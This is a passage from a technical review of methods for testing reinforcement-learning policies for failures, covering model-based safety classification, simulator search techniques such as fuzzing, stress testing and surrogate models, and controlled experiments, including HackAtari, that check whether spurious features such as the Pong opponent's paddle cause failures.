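where e_opt(s, a) is the optimistic estimate after taking action a, averaged over the possible next states. This has the same form as the action gap, but uses the model's probabilities instead of the policy's own values. At a red light with the car ahead moving, waiting keeps the agent safe and driving does not, so the state gets the highest possible rank even if the policy ignores the light.

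The algorithm repeats the following loop:

1. Calculate both estimates for every state.
2. Mark a state as safe if e_pes(s) ≥ δ, and as failing if e_opt(s) < δ.
3. Stop if the two estimates differ by less than a small ε in every state, or if the test budget has run out.
4. Rank the states and query the policy for its action in the m highest-ranked ones.
5. Delete all other actions from the model in those states and start again.

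(The paper's prose has "≤" in the test for failing states, where its pseudocode has "<". With δ = 1, the version in the prose would mark every state as failing.)

For example, suppose an agent can move left or right in a corridor of four cells, with lava to the left of cell 1 and a wall to the right of cell 4. At first, e_opt is 1 in every cell, because the agent could always turn away, and e_pes is 0, because it could always walk into the lava. Only cell 1 has a high rank, because in the other cells the agent can still turn back after either action.

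Suppose the algorithm queries the policy in cell 1 and the policy returns "right". The algorithm then deletes "left" from that cell, and no sequence of the remaining actions leads to the lava. The pessimistic estimate rises to 1 in all four cells, so this single query proves the whole corridor safe, whatever the policy does in cells 2 to 4.

If the policy goes left in cell 1, that cell is failing. Moving left from cell 2 now leads to certain failure, so the algorithm ranks cell 2 highest and tests it next. If the policy goes right there, cells 2 to 4 are safe and the search ends. If it goes left, the failing area grows to include cell 2, and the algorithm tests cell 3. The area spreads back from the hazard until it reaches states where the policy's decisions keep the agent out of the failing area.

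Some states in this area are failing only because of a mistake the policy makes later. If the policy walks left from cell 3 into the lava, all three cells are failing, but a better policy could still turn around in cell 1. The fault, in Schmalz and Jain's sense of a step from a safe state to an unsafe one, occurs only in cell 1. The tester can find it by returning to the original model and checking which of the policy's actions lower the optimistic estimate below δ. The tester can also use the original model to identify unavoidable failures, since every policy would fail from a state whose optimistic estimate is below δ before the first query.

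### Results on three tasks

Pranger and colleagues first tested the algorithm on a grid with 196 states (49 cells times four directions the agent can face), in which slippery tiles surround a patch of lava. They required the agent to avoid the lava with probability 1. After 33 queries in five rounds, the algorithm had classified every state, 145 as safe and 51 as failing. When they queried states in random order and kept everything else the same, they had to query almost all of them. They do not report how many of the 51 failures were avoidable.

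The policy in this test had always started training from the same state. A second policy, trained from random starting states, was safe in every state where safety was possible, and one round proved this. Lack of practice is therefore a likely explanation for the first policy's avoidable failures.

In the next task, a drone had to avoid buildings in the wind. The task had 25,517 states and a required safety probability of 0.95. Pranger and colleagues tested policies that other researchers had designed to be safe at five levels of wind noise. At the three lower levels, the policies were safe wherever that was possible. At the two highest, the algorithm found 15 and 775 states in which the policy failed although a safe alternative existed.

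Without this separation, simply counting failed tests would have given a very misleading picture of the policy with 15 avoidable failing states. Random testing of that policy produced 613 failed tests on average. The budget of 50,000 queries, with at most three steps per test, allowed roughly 17,000 tests, and only about ten of these would have started in one of the 15 states. Nearly all the other failed tests must have come from states where no policy could meet the requirement, or from bad luck in states where the policy did meet it.

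The ranking cut testing time by about 85 per cent at the lowest noise level, from 1,793 seconds with random sampling to 269, but by only about 40 per cent at the highest, from 4,016 seconds to 2,422.

The largest task was the Atari game Skiing, with about 2.2 million states. Pranger and colleagues grouped the important states into clusters by similarity and tested a random 20 per cent of each cluster. If any tested state failed, they marked the whole cluster as failing; otherwise they marked it as safe. With an average of 25 states per cluster, this cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five, about as expected from testing a fifth of the states. Total running time fell less, from 127 minutes to 86. Larger clusters saved fewer tests because the algorithm marked too many safe states as failing and then had to test more states around them. The policy avoided collisions unless it started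 too close to an obstacle.

Clustering removes the guarantee and can easily miss small failure regions inside otherwise safe clusters. If a tester samples five of a cluster's 25 states and only one of the 25 fails, the cluster passes 80 per cent of the time. With five failing states, it still passes about 29 per cent of the time. The method works best if the policy behaves alike in similar states. This is doubtful where a spurious feature changes the policy's action and the clustering gives that feature little weight.

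Pranger and colleagues also adapted the method to rewards by replacing the safety probabilities with expected returns. They tested a policy for navigating a 426-state map of part of Barcelona. The algorithm identified crossings where a wrong turn kept the agent from reaching its destination in time.

### The model and what it leaves out

The guarantee holds only for the model, so a state that the algorithm has proved safe may be unsafe if the real wind is stronger than the modelled wind. The model also has to be small enough for the algorithm to recalculate the estimates for every state in every round, and even ten features with ten values each give ten billion states.

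Spurious features make it harder to choose which states to test. Someone modelling a driving task would naturally include whatever affects the motion of the cars and leave out the colour of the sky. But if the policy's actions depend on the sky's colour, one state in the model corresponds to several inputs, and a query under a blue sky does not establish what the policy will do under a grey one. The tester has to add sky colour to the model, which multiplies the number of states by the number of colours. To include such features, the tester must either already suspect them or include every input the policy receives.

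Even with a complete model, the output shows only where the policy fails. In the traffic task, the algorithm would report failures at red lights with the car ahead moving, both for the copying policy and for a policy that had never practised this situation. To find out whether the other car's action causes the failures, the tester still needs interventions and comparison policies like those in ReCCoVER.

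Requiring a deterministic policy excludes agents that sample their actions from learned probabilities, as PPO agents do during training. A developer can make such an agent always take its most probable action, but the result then applies only to that version. Pranger and colleagues leave stochastic policies to future work, along with learning the model from experience in tasks with continuous states and actions. *DreamTest* also replaces the real environment with a learned model, which predicts the rest of an episode, including the agent's actions, from a starting configuration. It uses the model to predict which configurations will lead to failure, but it doesn't bound the policy's behavior in untested states.

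## Searching a simulator for failures

The algorithm of Pranger and colleagues needs a complete model of the environment. Most testers only have a simulator, which they can run but not analyse, so they search it by repeating a loop:

1. Propose a test configuration.
2. Run the policy from it until the episode ends.
3. Apply the oracle to decide whether the run passed.
4. Use the result to choose the next configuration.

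Search methods differ mainly in the last step. Nearly all runs of a well-trained policy pass, so a method has to get guidance from passing runs or from another source.

A search can also target failures other than accidents. *FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) searches for episodes in which a team of N agents shares its reward unevenly. It measures evenness with Jain's fairness index, (x₁ + … + x_N)² / (N(x₁² + … + x_N²)), where x_i is the total reward of agent i, and counts a failure when the index is at or below a threshold. If three robots earn 10, 10 and 0, the index is 400/600, or about 0.67.

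### Why random testing is wasteful

The simplest search draws every configuration at random, leaving out the last step. Lin and colleagues ran 100,000 random tests per task on well-trained agents and found only 226 failures in Cart Pole, 164 in Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft on a pad), 56 in Mountain Car (driving a weak car out of a valley) and 112 in Humanoid (keeping a two-legged robot upright as it walks).

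At the Mountain Car rate, a tester needs about 1,800 random tests on average to find one failure, and a batch of 1,000 finds none 57 per cent of the time. This hardly matters in a fast simulator, and Lin and colleagues' random tests reached the first Mountain Car failure in about ten seconds on average. But *DreamTest* points out that a single run can take tens of seconds in other simulators. At 30 seconds per run, 1,800 tests take 15 hours, and collecting 50 failures, which might be enough to start describing a region, takes about a month.

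One advantage of random testing is that the share of tests that fail estimates how often the policy fails on the configurations the simulator generates. A search that targets failures does not provide this estimate unless the tester corrects for the biased sampling.

### Backtracking from dead ends

Tappler and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, generated their tests from the environment, without using the policy. They began with a depth-first search, which tries one action after another in the simulator and follows each as far as it leads. When the search reaches an unsafe state (losing a life in Super Mario Bros.), it backs up to the last state with an untried action. It stops once it finds a sequence of actions that completes the task, which they call the reference trace.

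The states where the search had to back up are next to dangerous ones. Tappler and colleagues call a state bad if every policy is certain to reach an unsafe state from it. A boundary state is not bad itself but has an action that can lead to a bad state. If outcomes are random, the search must repeat each action to find its possible outcomes. It takes log(1 − c)/log(1 − p) repetitions to observe an outcome of probability p with confidence c, so an outcome with a probability of 0.1 needs 22 repetitions for 90 per cent confidence.

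To test an agent, the researchers replayed the recorded actions up to a boundary state and then let the agent play for 40 steps. The agent failed if it reached an unsafe state in that time. They also started some tests slightly before or after the boundary state, which exposed failures that the basic tests missed. An agent with a large set of actions failed about 38 per cent of the basic tests, while one that could only run and jump to the right failed 10 per cent. The search took a few minutes on a laptop.

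Unlike most other methods, these tests come with evidence that the agent could have avoided the failure. Each boundary state lies on a trace that completes the level, so the agent could have survived by taking the same actions, at least if the game responds the same way again. In a deterministic environment, every fault in Schmalz and Jain's sense also happens in a boundary state, so boundary states are the right kind of state to test.

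It only looks along one route, however. Tappler and colleagues partly made up for this by breeding further action sequences from the reference trace with a genetic algorithm, which rewarded sequences for reaching new states and for earning a high return. They used these to put the agent in a wider range of states and compared its return with that of the original sequence. (Their printed formula for new states subtracts the two sets in the wrong order. An implementation should count the states in the new sequence that earlier ones did not visit.)

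The method also requires a task that blind search can complete. Two actions are enough for most levels of Super Mario, but a humanoid robot has to set the force at 17 joints at every step, so blind search would have little chance of making it walk.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing, a method from software testing, feeds a program many slightly altered inputs. MDPFuzz, published by Pang and colleagues in 2022, applied it to agents. It keeps a pool of configurations, alters one and runs the policy. It is more likely to reuse configurations that earned little reward, and it also uses a statistical model to estimate how unusual the visited states were. CureFuzz, by He and colleagues, instead uses a measure of curiosity to choose which configurations to reuse. Mazouni and colleagues used quality-diversity search, which keeps a separate best candidate for each type of behaviour.

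All three methods rely heavily on reward and work best if the reward falls as the policy gets closer to failing. Lin and colleagues tested this in their four tasks. The table gives the average number of tests each method needed to find its first failure.

| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
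| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality-diversity search | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |

In Mountain Car, low-reward runs surround the failures, so MDPFuzz can follow the reward towards them. In Cart Pole, all passing runs earn the same reward, so the reward can't guide the search. The fuzzers still kept testing close to earlier configurations, and so did much worse than random testing. In Lunar Lander, the reward was misleading because some runs from the centre of the configuration space passed with a low reward, while the failures lay towards a corner.

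The count of 96 tests for MDPFuzz in Mountain Car appears to leave out the 2,000 passing configurations that Lin and colleagues first gave both fuzzers. At the speed of their random tests, 2,000 runs would take over nine seconds, but the reported total for MDPFuzz is 4.7 seconds. With the preparation included, MDPFuzz would need about as many tests as random testing.

The comparison is also unfair to the fuzzers because it stops at the first failure. After finding one failure, a fuzzer can often find many more nearby, which helps a tester learn how far a failure region extends.

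### Bayesian optimisation

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021), in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, used a statistical model to choose the next test. In this kind of search, each run gets a score for how close it came to breaking a safety rule, for instance the smallest distance between two cars. A Gaussian process then predicts the score of untested configurations and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. One common rule tests the configuration c with the lowest value of

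μ(c) − κσ(c)

where μ is the predicted score, σ its uncertainty and κ a number that sets how much the search favours uncertain configurations. Suppose the model predicts a gap of 3 metres for one configuration, with an uncertainty of 0.5, and 5 metres for another, with an uncertainty of 3. With κ = 1, the values are 2.5 and 2, so the search tests the second configuration even though its predicted gap is larger.

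A search guided by a predictive model can find failures in very few runs if the configuration has few parameters. With more parameters, the model needs more runs to make useful predictions, and the time needed to fit a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs. On the 24-parameter parking task in *DreamTest*, for example, a Gaussian process trained on past episodes found between one and three new failures in 50 tests, although it might have done better if it had updated its predictions after each run.

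Standard versions assume that similar configurations give similar results, as does the clustering of Pranger and colleagues. But in the traffic task, changing only the colour of the light can turn a safe run of the copying policy into a violation.

### Adaptive stress testing

Lee and colleagues introduced adaptive stress testing in 2015 to test aircraft collision avoidance systems. The method uses a second agent that controls whatever the tested policy cannot, such as the movements of other vehicles or sensor noise. At each step, this agent picks a disturbance x and receives the reward log p(x), where p(x) is the probability of that disturbance in normal operation. The agent receives a large penalty if the episode ends without a failure.

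Because each disturbance's probability is conditional on what came before it, the logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence, and the most likely path to failure earns the highest return. If the car ahead runs a red light with probability 0.001, a failure that needs only this event carries a penalty of 6.9. A failure that needs two independent events with probability 0.01 each carries a penalty of 9.2, so the agent gets a higher return from the first.

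The result depends on the probabilities the tester assigns. If the simulator's traffic model gives other cars zero probability of running a red light, the log-probability of that event is minus infinity and the second agent will never try it. A tester can easily make this mistake with a spurious feature, since the feature's regularity is what misled the policy. The second agent may also keep returning to the same path to failure.

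The tester can learn little about the policy's overall failure rate from the most likely failure, but can estimate that rate from the search's runs by importance sampling. Suppose the search draws a sequence of disturbances from a distribution q, while normal operation follows p. Each run gets the weight p/q, and the estimated failure probability is the total weight of the failing runs divided by the number of runs. For example, suppose the car ahead runs the light with probability 0.001 in normal operation, but the search makes it do so in half of 1,000 runs. If the policy fails in exactly those 500 runs, each has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Their weights add up to 1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct failure rate of 0.001.

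Importance resampling uses the same weights to redraw runs from the collection of failures, choosing those with high weights more often. The new sample shows which kinds of failure would be common in practice. Neither technique can account for failures the search never produces, so the estimate may be far too low while looking precise. (Statistical bounds on missed failures are a separate matter.)

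### Failure predictors trained on the agent's own log

An agent goes through thousands of episodes in training and fails in many of them. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato and colleagues (2018) used the record of these episodes to train a surrogate model that predicts, with little computation, whether a configuration will lead to failure. They assumed that earlier, weaker versions of the agent often failed in the same kinds of situations where the finished agent still occasionally fails. In the simplest version, the tester draws many random configurations and runs only those with the highest predicted chance of failure.

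*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) adds a search to this approach in a tool called INDAGO. The tool trains a small neural network on configurations and outcomes recorded during the agent's training, leaving out the earliest part because an untrained agent fails almost everywhere. It then alters configurations to raise the predicted chance of failure, using either hill climbing, which improves one configuration in small steps, or a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters members of a population. Both methods work best when they start from recorded failures and change the parameter that most affects the prediction.

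The table gives the average number of failures in 100 proposed configurations on three tasks: parking a car between other cars, keeping a humanoid robot upright, and driving along a track.

| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uesato-style sampling | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing from recorded failures | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Genetic algorithm from recorded failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |
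| Replaying recorded failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |

Biagiola and Tonella's headline result, 50 per cent more failures than sampling, is for hill climbing, which they preferred to the genetic algorithm because it found more varied failures. The predictor behind these results was weak. On Parking, only 24 per cent of the configurations it flagged had failed, and it identified just 17 per cent of the failures. A weak predictor can still help because the search only needs an indication of which changes make failure more likely.

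The last row shows that rerunning old failures on the parking task, with no search, beat both versions of INDAGO. Biagiola and Tonella therefore trained a second set of agents in easier environments. The old failures were nearly useless for these agents (one or two failures per 100), but INDAGO still found 3, 12 and 10 failures on the three tasks, using a model that predicted how close each run came to failing. So the search has some value beyond reusing the log, but a tester who has a log should replay its failures first because this takes little effort.

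Biagiola and Tonella also checked whether the failures were avoidable. They continued training each agent on the configurations in which it had failed, and in every case it learned to pass them.

### Prior Random Testing

Lin and colleagues designed Prior Random Testing (PRT), published in 2026, for agents that almost never fail. PRT places each new test far from the previous ones and favors configurations where a person expects the task to be hardest. It does not use the rewards or the outcomes of earlier tests.

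The tester first sets a lower and an upper limit for every parameter. Finding the emptiest spot among many parameters at once is computationally hard, so PRT fills in the new configuration one parameter at a time:

1. For each remaining parameter, find the largest gap between the values already tested. A gap between two values counts as half its width, because that is how far its midpoint is from either one. A gap between a value and a limit counts in full.
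2. Choose the parameter with the largest gap relative to its range. Place the new value near the middle of that gap, or near the limit if the gap is at the edge.
3. Keep only the earlier tests closest to the new value in this parameter, then go back to the first step until every parameter has a value.

For example, suppose earlier tests used the values 0.3 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The midpoint 0.55 is 0.25 away from both, but 0 is 0.3 away from the nearest value, so PRT moves to 0.

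Without the third step, PRT could spread the values of each parameter evenly and still leave whole combinations untested. With n earlier tests and M parameters, the step keeps a fraction of about n^(−1/M) of the remaining tests after each choice. For 100 tests and four parameters, this leaves about 32 tests after the first choice, 10 after the second and 3 after the third.

PRT also adds randomness to each value, controlled by a confidence setting λ. At λ = 1, the value is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap, and higher settings keep it closer to the target. Lin and colleagues used λ = 20, at which 89 per cent of values in an interior gap fall within the first tenth of the distance from the midpoint to the edge.

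Because gaps at the limits count in full, PRT tests extreme values early. This suits Cart Pole, where the task gets harder as the cart starts further from the centre and the pole moves faster. In Mountain Car, the hardest start is at rest at the bottom of the valley, near the middle of the position and velocity scales. Lin and colleagues therefore rearranged the scales so that tests meant for the limits land in the middle. On a scale from 0 to 1, a value t becomes 0.5 − t in the lower half and 1.5 − t in the upper half.

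PRT found its first failure after an average of 63 tests in Cart Pole, 70 in Lunar Lander, 444 in Mountain Car and 525 in Humanoid, which is 58 to 87 per cent fewer tests than random testing needed. In Humanoid, its advantage over CureFuzz and quality-diversity search was not statistically significant, but PRT had fewer very long searches. Its longest search took 1,461 tests, compared with 3,069 for random testing and nearly 8,000 for each of the other two methods.

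The human judgement about difficulty helped even though it was sometimes inaccurate. In Mountain Car, the failures clustered around a starting position of −0.3, while PRT concentrated on −0.5. A tester who misjudged the task more badly might lose most of the advantage, although the even spread would eventually lead PRT to test the rest of the space.

To see where failures lie, Lin and colleagues then ran up to 100,000 PRT tests on each of nine agents, three for each task except Humanoid. Humanoid has 47 parameters, so even two values for each would give about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ combinations, far too many to map. In the other tasks, blocks of failures appeared where the task was hardest, and in similar places for agents trained with different algorithms. Isolated failures did not follow this pattern, and PRT found them only because it spreads its tests evenly.

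A block that appears for every training algorithm probably reflects a hard task more than a fault specific to one policy. Causal confusion could also affect every algorithm if they all share the same misleading training data, but it can occur where the task is easy. For example, an agent at a red light only has to wait, even if the car ahead is moving. A tester looking for spurious features should therefore not rely on the priority for hard tasks, and may want to use a low λ or prioritize unusual combinations of features instead.

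### DreamTest's imagined episodes

INDAGO's surrogate uses only the configuration and outcome of each training episode, while *DreamTest* also uses everything that happens in between. Its world model learns to predict the next observation, the reward, the agent's next action, whether the episode ends and whether it ends in failure, so it can generate whole episodes without the simulator.

The model learns to recognize failure only from the last step of each recorded episode. Its failure prediction at step t, written y_t, is therefore most meaningful if the episode really ends there. DreamTest weights each prediction by the probability of that ending. If d_t is the predicted probability that the episode ends at step t, having lasted that long, the weight is

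w_t = (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − d_{t−1}) × d_t

and the score of the imagined episode is w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … up to the last step. Any probability left over at the end goes to the last step. DreamTest generates several episodes per configuration and averages their scores.

An imagined episode might have three steps, with ending probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 and failure predictions of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4. The weights are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.36, and the remaining 0.09 is added to the last weight, making it 0.45. The score is the weighted sum of the predictions, 0.02 + 0.405 + 0.18 = 0.605. Using only the last prediction would give 0.4, and using the highest would give 0.9. Both simpler rules were significantly worse at ranking configurations on all three test tasks: Parking, Humanoid and DonkeyCar, the simulator behind INDAGO's driving task.

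The researchers combined DreamTest with three kinds of search: ranking a pool of random configurations, a genetic algorithm, and hill climbing. Each combination proposed 50 configurations, which the researchers ran in the simulator. They counted only novel failures, meaning failures on configurations not already marked as failing in the log. The table compares the best combination using DreamTest with the best using another surrogate, both of which average the predictions of ten models.

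| | DreamTest | Best other surrogate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 29% |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | 22% |
| DonkeyCar | 12.2 | 6.8 | 79% |

The gain on Humanoid is not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The choice of search method also matters a lot. With DreamTest, hill climbing worked best on Parking and ranking worked best on the other two tasks, which a tester would not know beforehand. With the genetic algorithm, DreamTest found fewer novel failures than INDAGO's classifier on both Parking (10.1 against 11.2) and DonkeyCar (3.8 against 5.5), but neither difference was significant.

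The imagined episodes help most when a failure develops over time. When the researchers kept the trained model but predicted failure directly from the configuration, its ability to rank failures fell by more than half on DonkeyCar. That ability hardly changed on Humanoid, probably because the robot's starting posture largely determines whether it falls.

Training one model takes about 20 minutes on Parking and Humanoid and an hour on DonkeyCar, and the best results need ten models. Ranking 3,000 configurations then takes about 30 seconds. The training is worthwhile if each simulator run takes a long time. In the fast simulators that Lin and colleagues used for Cart Pole or Mountain Car, thousands of random tests would finish before the first model had trained.

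DreamTest may miss failures caused by spurious features because it predicts the agent's actions with a copy of the policy learned from the log and never queries the real policy. If the car ahead almost always obeyed the light in training, the log contains few examples of what the agent does when that car runs a red light. The copy might then predict that the agent will wait at a red light that the real policy would run. The researchers tested DreamTest on starting positions and roads outside the training range, where it made the best predictions on average, but they did not test it on broken correlations. They plan to query the real policy in future work.

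### Stale labels and replayed failures

*DreamTest* also found two faults in earlier evaluations of surrogates. One is that they measured the surrogates' predictions against the labels in the training log. Each label records whether the agent failed at that point in training, but the agent kept learning afterwards, so the label may no longer be true of the finished policy.

Rerunning 4,547 Parking configurations with the final agent changed 91 labels (2 per cent), 71 from fail to pass and 20 from pass to fail. This lowered the failure rate from 2.6 to 1.4 per cent. Because failures are so rare, the 71 made up about 60 per cent of the failures originally recorded in this set. A surrogate that predicted the old labels perfectly would therefore be wrong about most of the failures it predicted.

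If learning were the only cause of the label changes, most would go from fail to pass, as they did on Parking. But on Humanoid, 439 failures became passes and 406 passes became failures, and on DonkeyCar, more labels changed to fail (291) than to pass (227). Biagiola and Tonella note that the Humanoid and driving simulators can produce different outcomes from the same configuration, so many of these changes may be due to chance. On those tasks, they ran each configuration ten times and counted a failure only if the agent failed in more than half the runs, whereas DreamTest's new labels come from a single run.

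A log can also give a wrong idea of how often the policy fails in general. On DonkeyCar, the policy failed on 12.8 per cent of the logged tracks when the researchers reran them, but random testing found fewer than one failure in 50 new tracks.

The other fault affects searches that start from recorded failures. INDAGO's hill climbing keeps the original configuration as a candidate and returns it if no change raises the predicted chance of failure. Its genetic algorithm regularly adds recorded failures to its population. Either search can therefore return a failure that was already in the log, and earlier evaluations counted this as a success.

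On DonkeyCar, DreamTest found by far the most failures with the genetic algorithm, an average of 36.8 in 50 tests, but 33.0 of these were exact copies of recorded failures and only 3.8 were new. The researchers suggest that accurate predictions made the problem worse by keeping the search close to a known failure. The 42 driving failures that INDAGO found with its genetic algorithm may also include many such copies, since Biagiola and Tonella did not exclude them.

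Even the count of novel failures can overstate their variety, because a configuration counts as new if any parameter differs from the recorded one after rounding to four decimal places. In Humanoid, where each parameter varies by up to 0.03 in either direction, changing one of the 47 parameters by 0.0001 is enough. The researchers therefore also grouped the failures by how the runs unfolded. In DonkeyCar, the failures found by the genetic algorithm fell into only 1.1 groups per search on average, compared with 4.8 for those found by ranking.

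The number of failures a search finds means little unless they are failures of the final policy, copies and near-copies are left out, and, if the simulator is random, the result is backed by repeated runs.

### What a search leaves open

Most of these methods return a list of configurations from which the policy failed. A DonkeyCar configuration, for example, consists of twelve commands for building a road, such as "straight for two units" or "left for three". The commands do not identify which bend caused the failure or what in the camera image misled the agent.

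Grouping the failures only partly helps to explain them. DreamTest groups DonkeyCar failures by how the car drifted from the centre of the road, so a crash caused by excessive speed can fall into the same group as one caused by a misleading shadow. STARLA, another genetic search, goes further by learning which combinations of abstract states tend to precede failure.

The list also depends on where the search looked. In Lin and colleagues' Cart Pole experiments, quality-diversity search found many failures but missed those that start with the cart near the left edge and almost still. A failure region drawn from its results would leave these out, and the density of failures elsewhere would partly reflect the search returning to places where it had already found failures.

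Some failures cannot be found by any search over configurations. INDAGO generates only configurations that satisfy the same rules as the training configurations. If a traffic simulator always makes the car ahead obey the light, the policy that copies that car will pass the test from every permitted starting position, however long the search runs. A tester can expose the failure only by intervening to change what the car ahead does.

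## Testing whether a spurious feature caused the failure

If a tester makes the car ahead run a red light and the policy's success rate drops, the policy may have been copying that car, or the violation may have made the crossing harder for any driver. Any test that changes the environment and records a lower return has the same ambiguity. To resolve it, the tester has to find out how much harder the change made the task.

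### The basic design

The tester breaks the correlation between the suspected feature and the right action while holding everything else fixed, then runs both the policy under test and a control policy under that change. The control must perform the task well without using the suspected feature. One of ReCCoVER's feature-subset policies can serve as the control if its subset excludes that feature.

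In an invented example from the traffic task, the car ahead obeys the light in the normal condition, and the tester makes it drive through every red light in the broken condition. The control policy never receives the other car's current action. Each policy makes 100 runs in each condition, and a run succeeds if the agent reaches the goal without a crash or a violation.

| | Correlation intact | Correlation broken | Drop |
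|---|---|---|---|
| Tested policy | 98% | 20% | 78 points |
| Control policy | 97% | 95% | 2 points |

The control's drop of 2 points estimates the effect of the added difficulty. Subtracting it from the tested policy's drop leaves a difference in differences of 76 points, the part that difficulty does not explain. The standard error is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p)/n over the four cells, where p is the success rate and n the number of runs. It comes to √0.00256, or about 5 points, so a 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 66 to 86 points. If the control had fallen to 40 per cent, the difference would have been only 21 points, and most of the tested policy's drop would have come from the harder task.

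The subtraction assumes that the tested policy would have lost as much as the control if it had not relied on the feature. This is more plausible when the two start at nearly the same level, as they do here, and have had similar training. Using the same 100 starting configurations in both conditions also helps, because neither condition can then get easier starts by chance.

The control policy does not rule out unfamiliarity as the cause of the failure. Neural networks can behave badly in any state that looks unlike their training, and a car driving through a red light looks unusual. The tester can check this with a sham change that is about as unfamiliar but leaves the suspected correlation intact. For example, the car ahead could start from a cell where it never started in training but still obey the light. If the tested policy still succeeds 97 per cent of the time, unfamiliarity alone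 is an unlikely cause.

These runs all test one trained network, so they can support a claim about that network, which is usually what a developer wants before deployment. Showing that a training method produces the fault requires testing several networks trained from different random seeds, and the number of networks then matters more than the number of runs.

### Changes that make the task easier

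A tester can choose a change that ought to make the task easier, instead of measuring the added difficulty. HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games, takes this approach. The source code of the games is not public, so HackAtari overwrites values in a game's memory while the game runs. This can recolour objects, stop cars or remove enemies.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used it to test agents trained only on the original games. Their main comparison covers 17 games with one to four variations each. To control for difficulty, they recruited 128 people online (134 according to their results section) for a study of 15 games with one variation each. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and its variation for another 15.

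The table gives some of the scores before and after the change. IMPALA is another training algorithm, and its agents also had a more complex network than most of the other agents.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
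| River Raid: shooting restricted | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 | 2,407 → 13,223 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved by three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Every algorithm's overall score fell on the variations. IMPALA held up better than the other pixel-based agents, but still lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games in the human study. People improved on 13 of the 15, but did worse in Ms. Pac-Man and slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player constantly. Blüml and colleagues count all 15 variations as simplifications, but these two don't meet their definition, which says people's scores should hold steady or rise.

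People are also an imperfect control in the other games. Everyone played the variation last, so part of the improvement may come from practice. Many players were also beginners. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, they averaged −15.2 on the original game, so they had little room to get worse.

The study's measure of change can make this hard to see. It divides the change in score by the difference between the original score and that of an agent that acts at random. In Pong, the random agent scores −20.6 and the players started only 5.4 points above that, so their gain of 3 points counts as an improvement of 55 per cent. A tester should also look at the raw scores.

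The PPO agents also receive small greyscale images rather than the colour picture a person sees, and a red ball may be harder to make out against the background in greyscale. If so, their collapse in Breakout would partly reflect lost information, which a person watching in colour would not notice.

One of the colour changes can serve as a control. When the tool coloured all the blocks in Breakout red and left the paddle and ball alone, PPO scored 413, slightly above its original 391, so a new colour somewhere on the screen is not enough to make the agent fail. The collapse depends on the colour of the paddle and the ball, but the scores don't show whether the agent was relying on the old colour or had trouble seeing the new one.

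### Training on the changed task

Another control avoids these problems by training a new agent on the changed game. If the new agent does well, the game is still winnable and can still be learned from the same kind of input. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) did this with PPO in *HackAtari*, the paper that introduced the tool.

| Game and change | Trained and tested on the original | Trained on the original, tested on the change | Trained and tested on the change |
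|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Boxing: one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

In Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, agents retrained on the changed versions did about as well as the original agents had done on the original games. The changed versions are therefore no harder for PPO to learn, and the original agents' scores dropped because of what those agents had learned. In Ms. Pac-Man, what they learned need not be a spurious feature. An agent that has memorized a route through one maze will fail in another, and Delfosse and colleagues interpret the result this way.

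In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong the retrained agents scored nothing, so these drops are much weaker evidence of a shortcut. In Kangaroo the player earns points by punching monkeys and by reaching her joey at the top of the level. Without the monkeys, an agent has to climb a long way before it gets its first reward, and the agent trained with PPO apparently never got that far. The original agent probably didn't either, and scored by punching monkeys instead. That is a defect if the developer wanted the agent to rescue the joey, but the original score did reward punching monkeys. Fixing it requires a different reward or better exploration, so searching for a misleading feature in the image would waste the tester's time.

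The human control and the training control can give conflicting results. When one arm was disabled in Boxing, people's average score fell from 0.6 to −12.8, which suggests a harder game, but an agent trained on that version scored 82.2. The agent's result is more relevant for judging a trained agent because it comes from a learner with the same inputs and actions. However, the training control requires a full training run for each change, while a human study requires no agent training.

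### The Pong shortcut

The clearest case of a spurious feature in these games is the opponent's paddle in Pong. The game moves this paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height, and agents learn to use it. They play almost perfectly as long as the opponent keeps following the ball.

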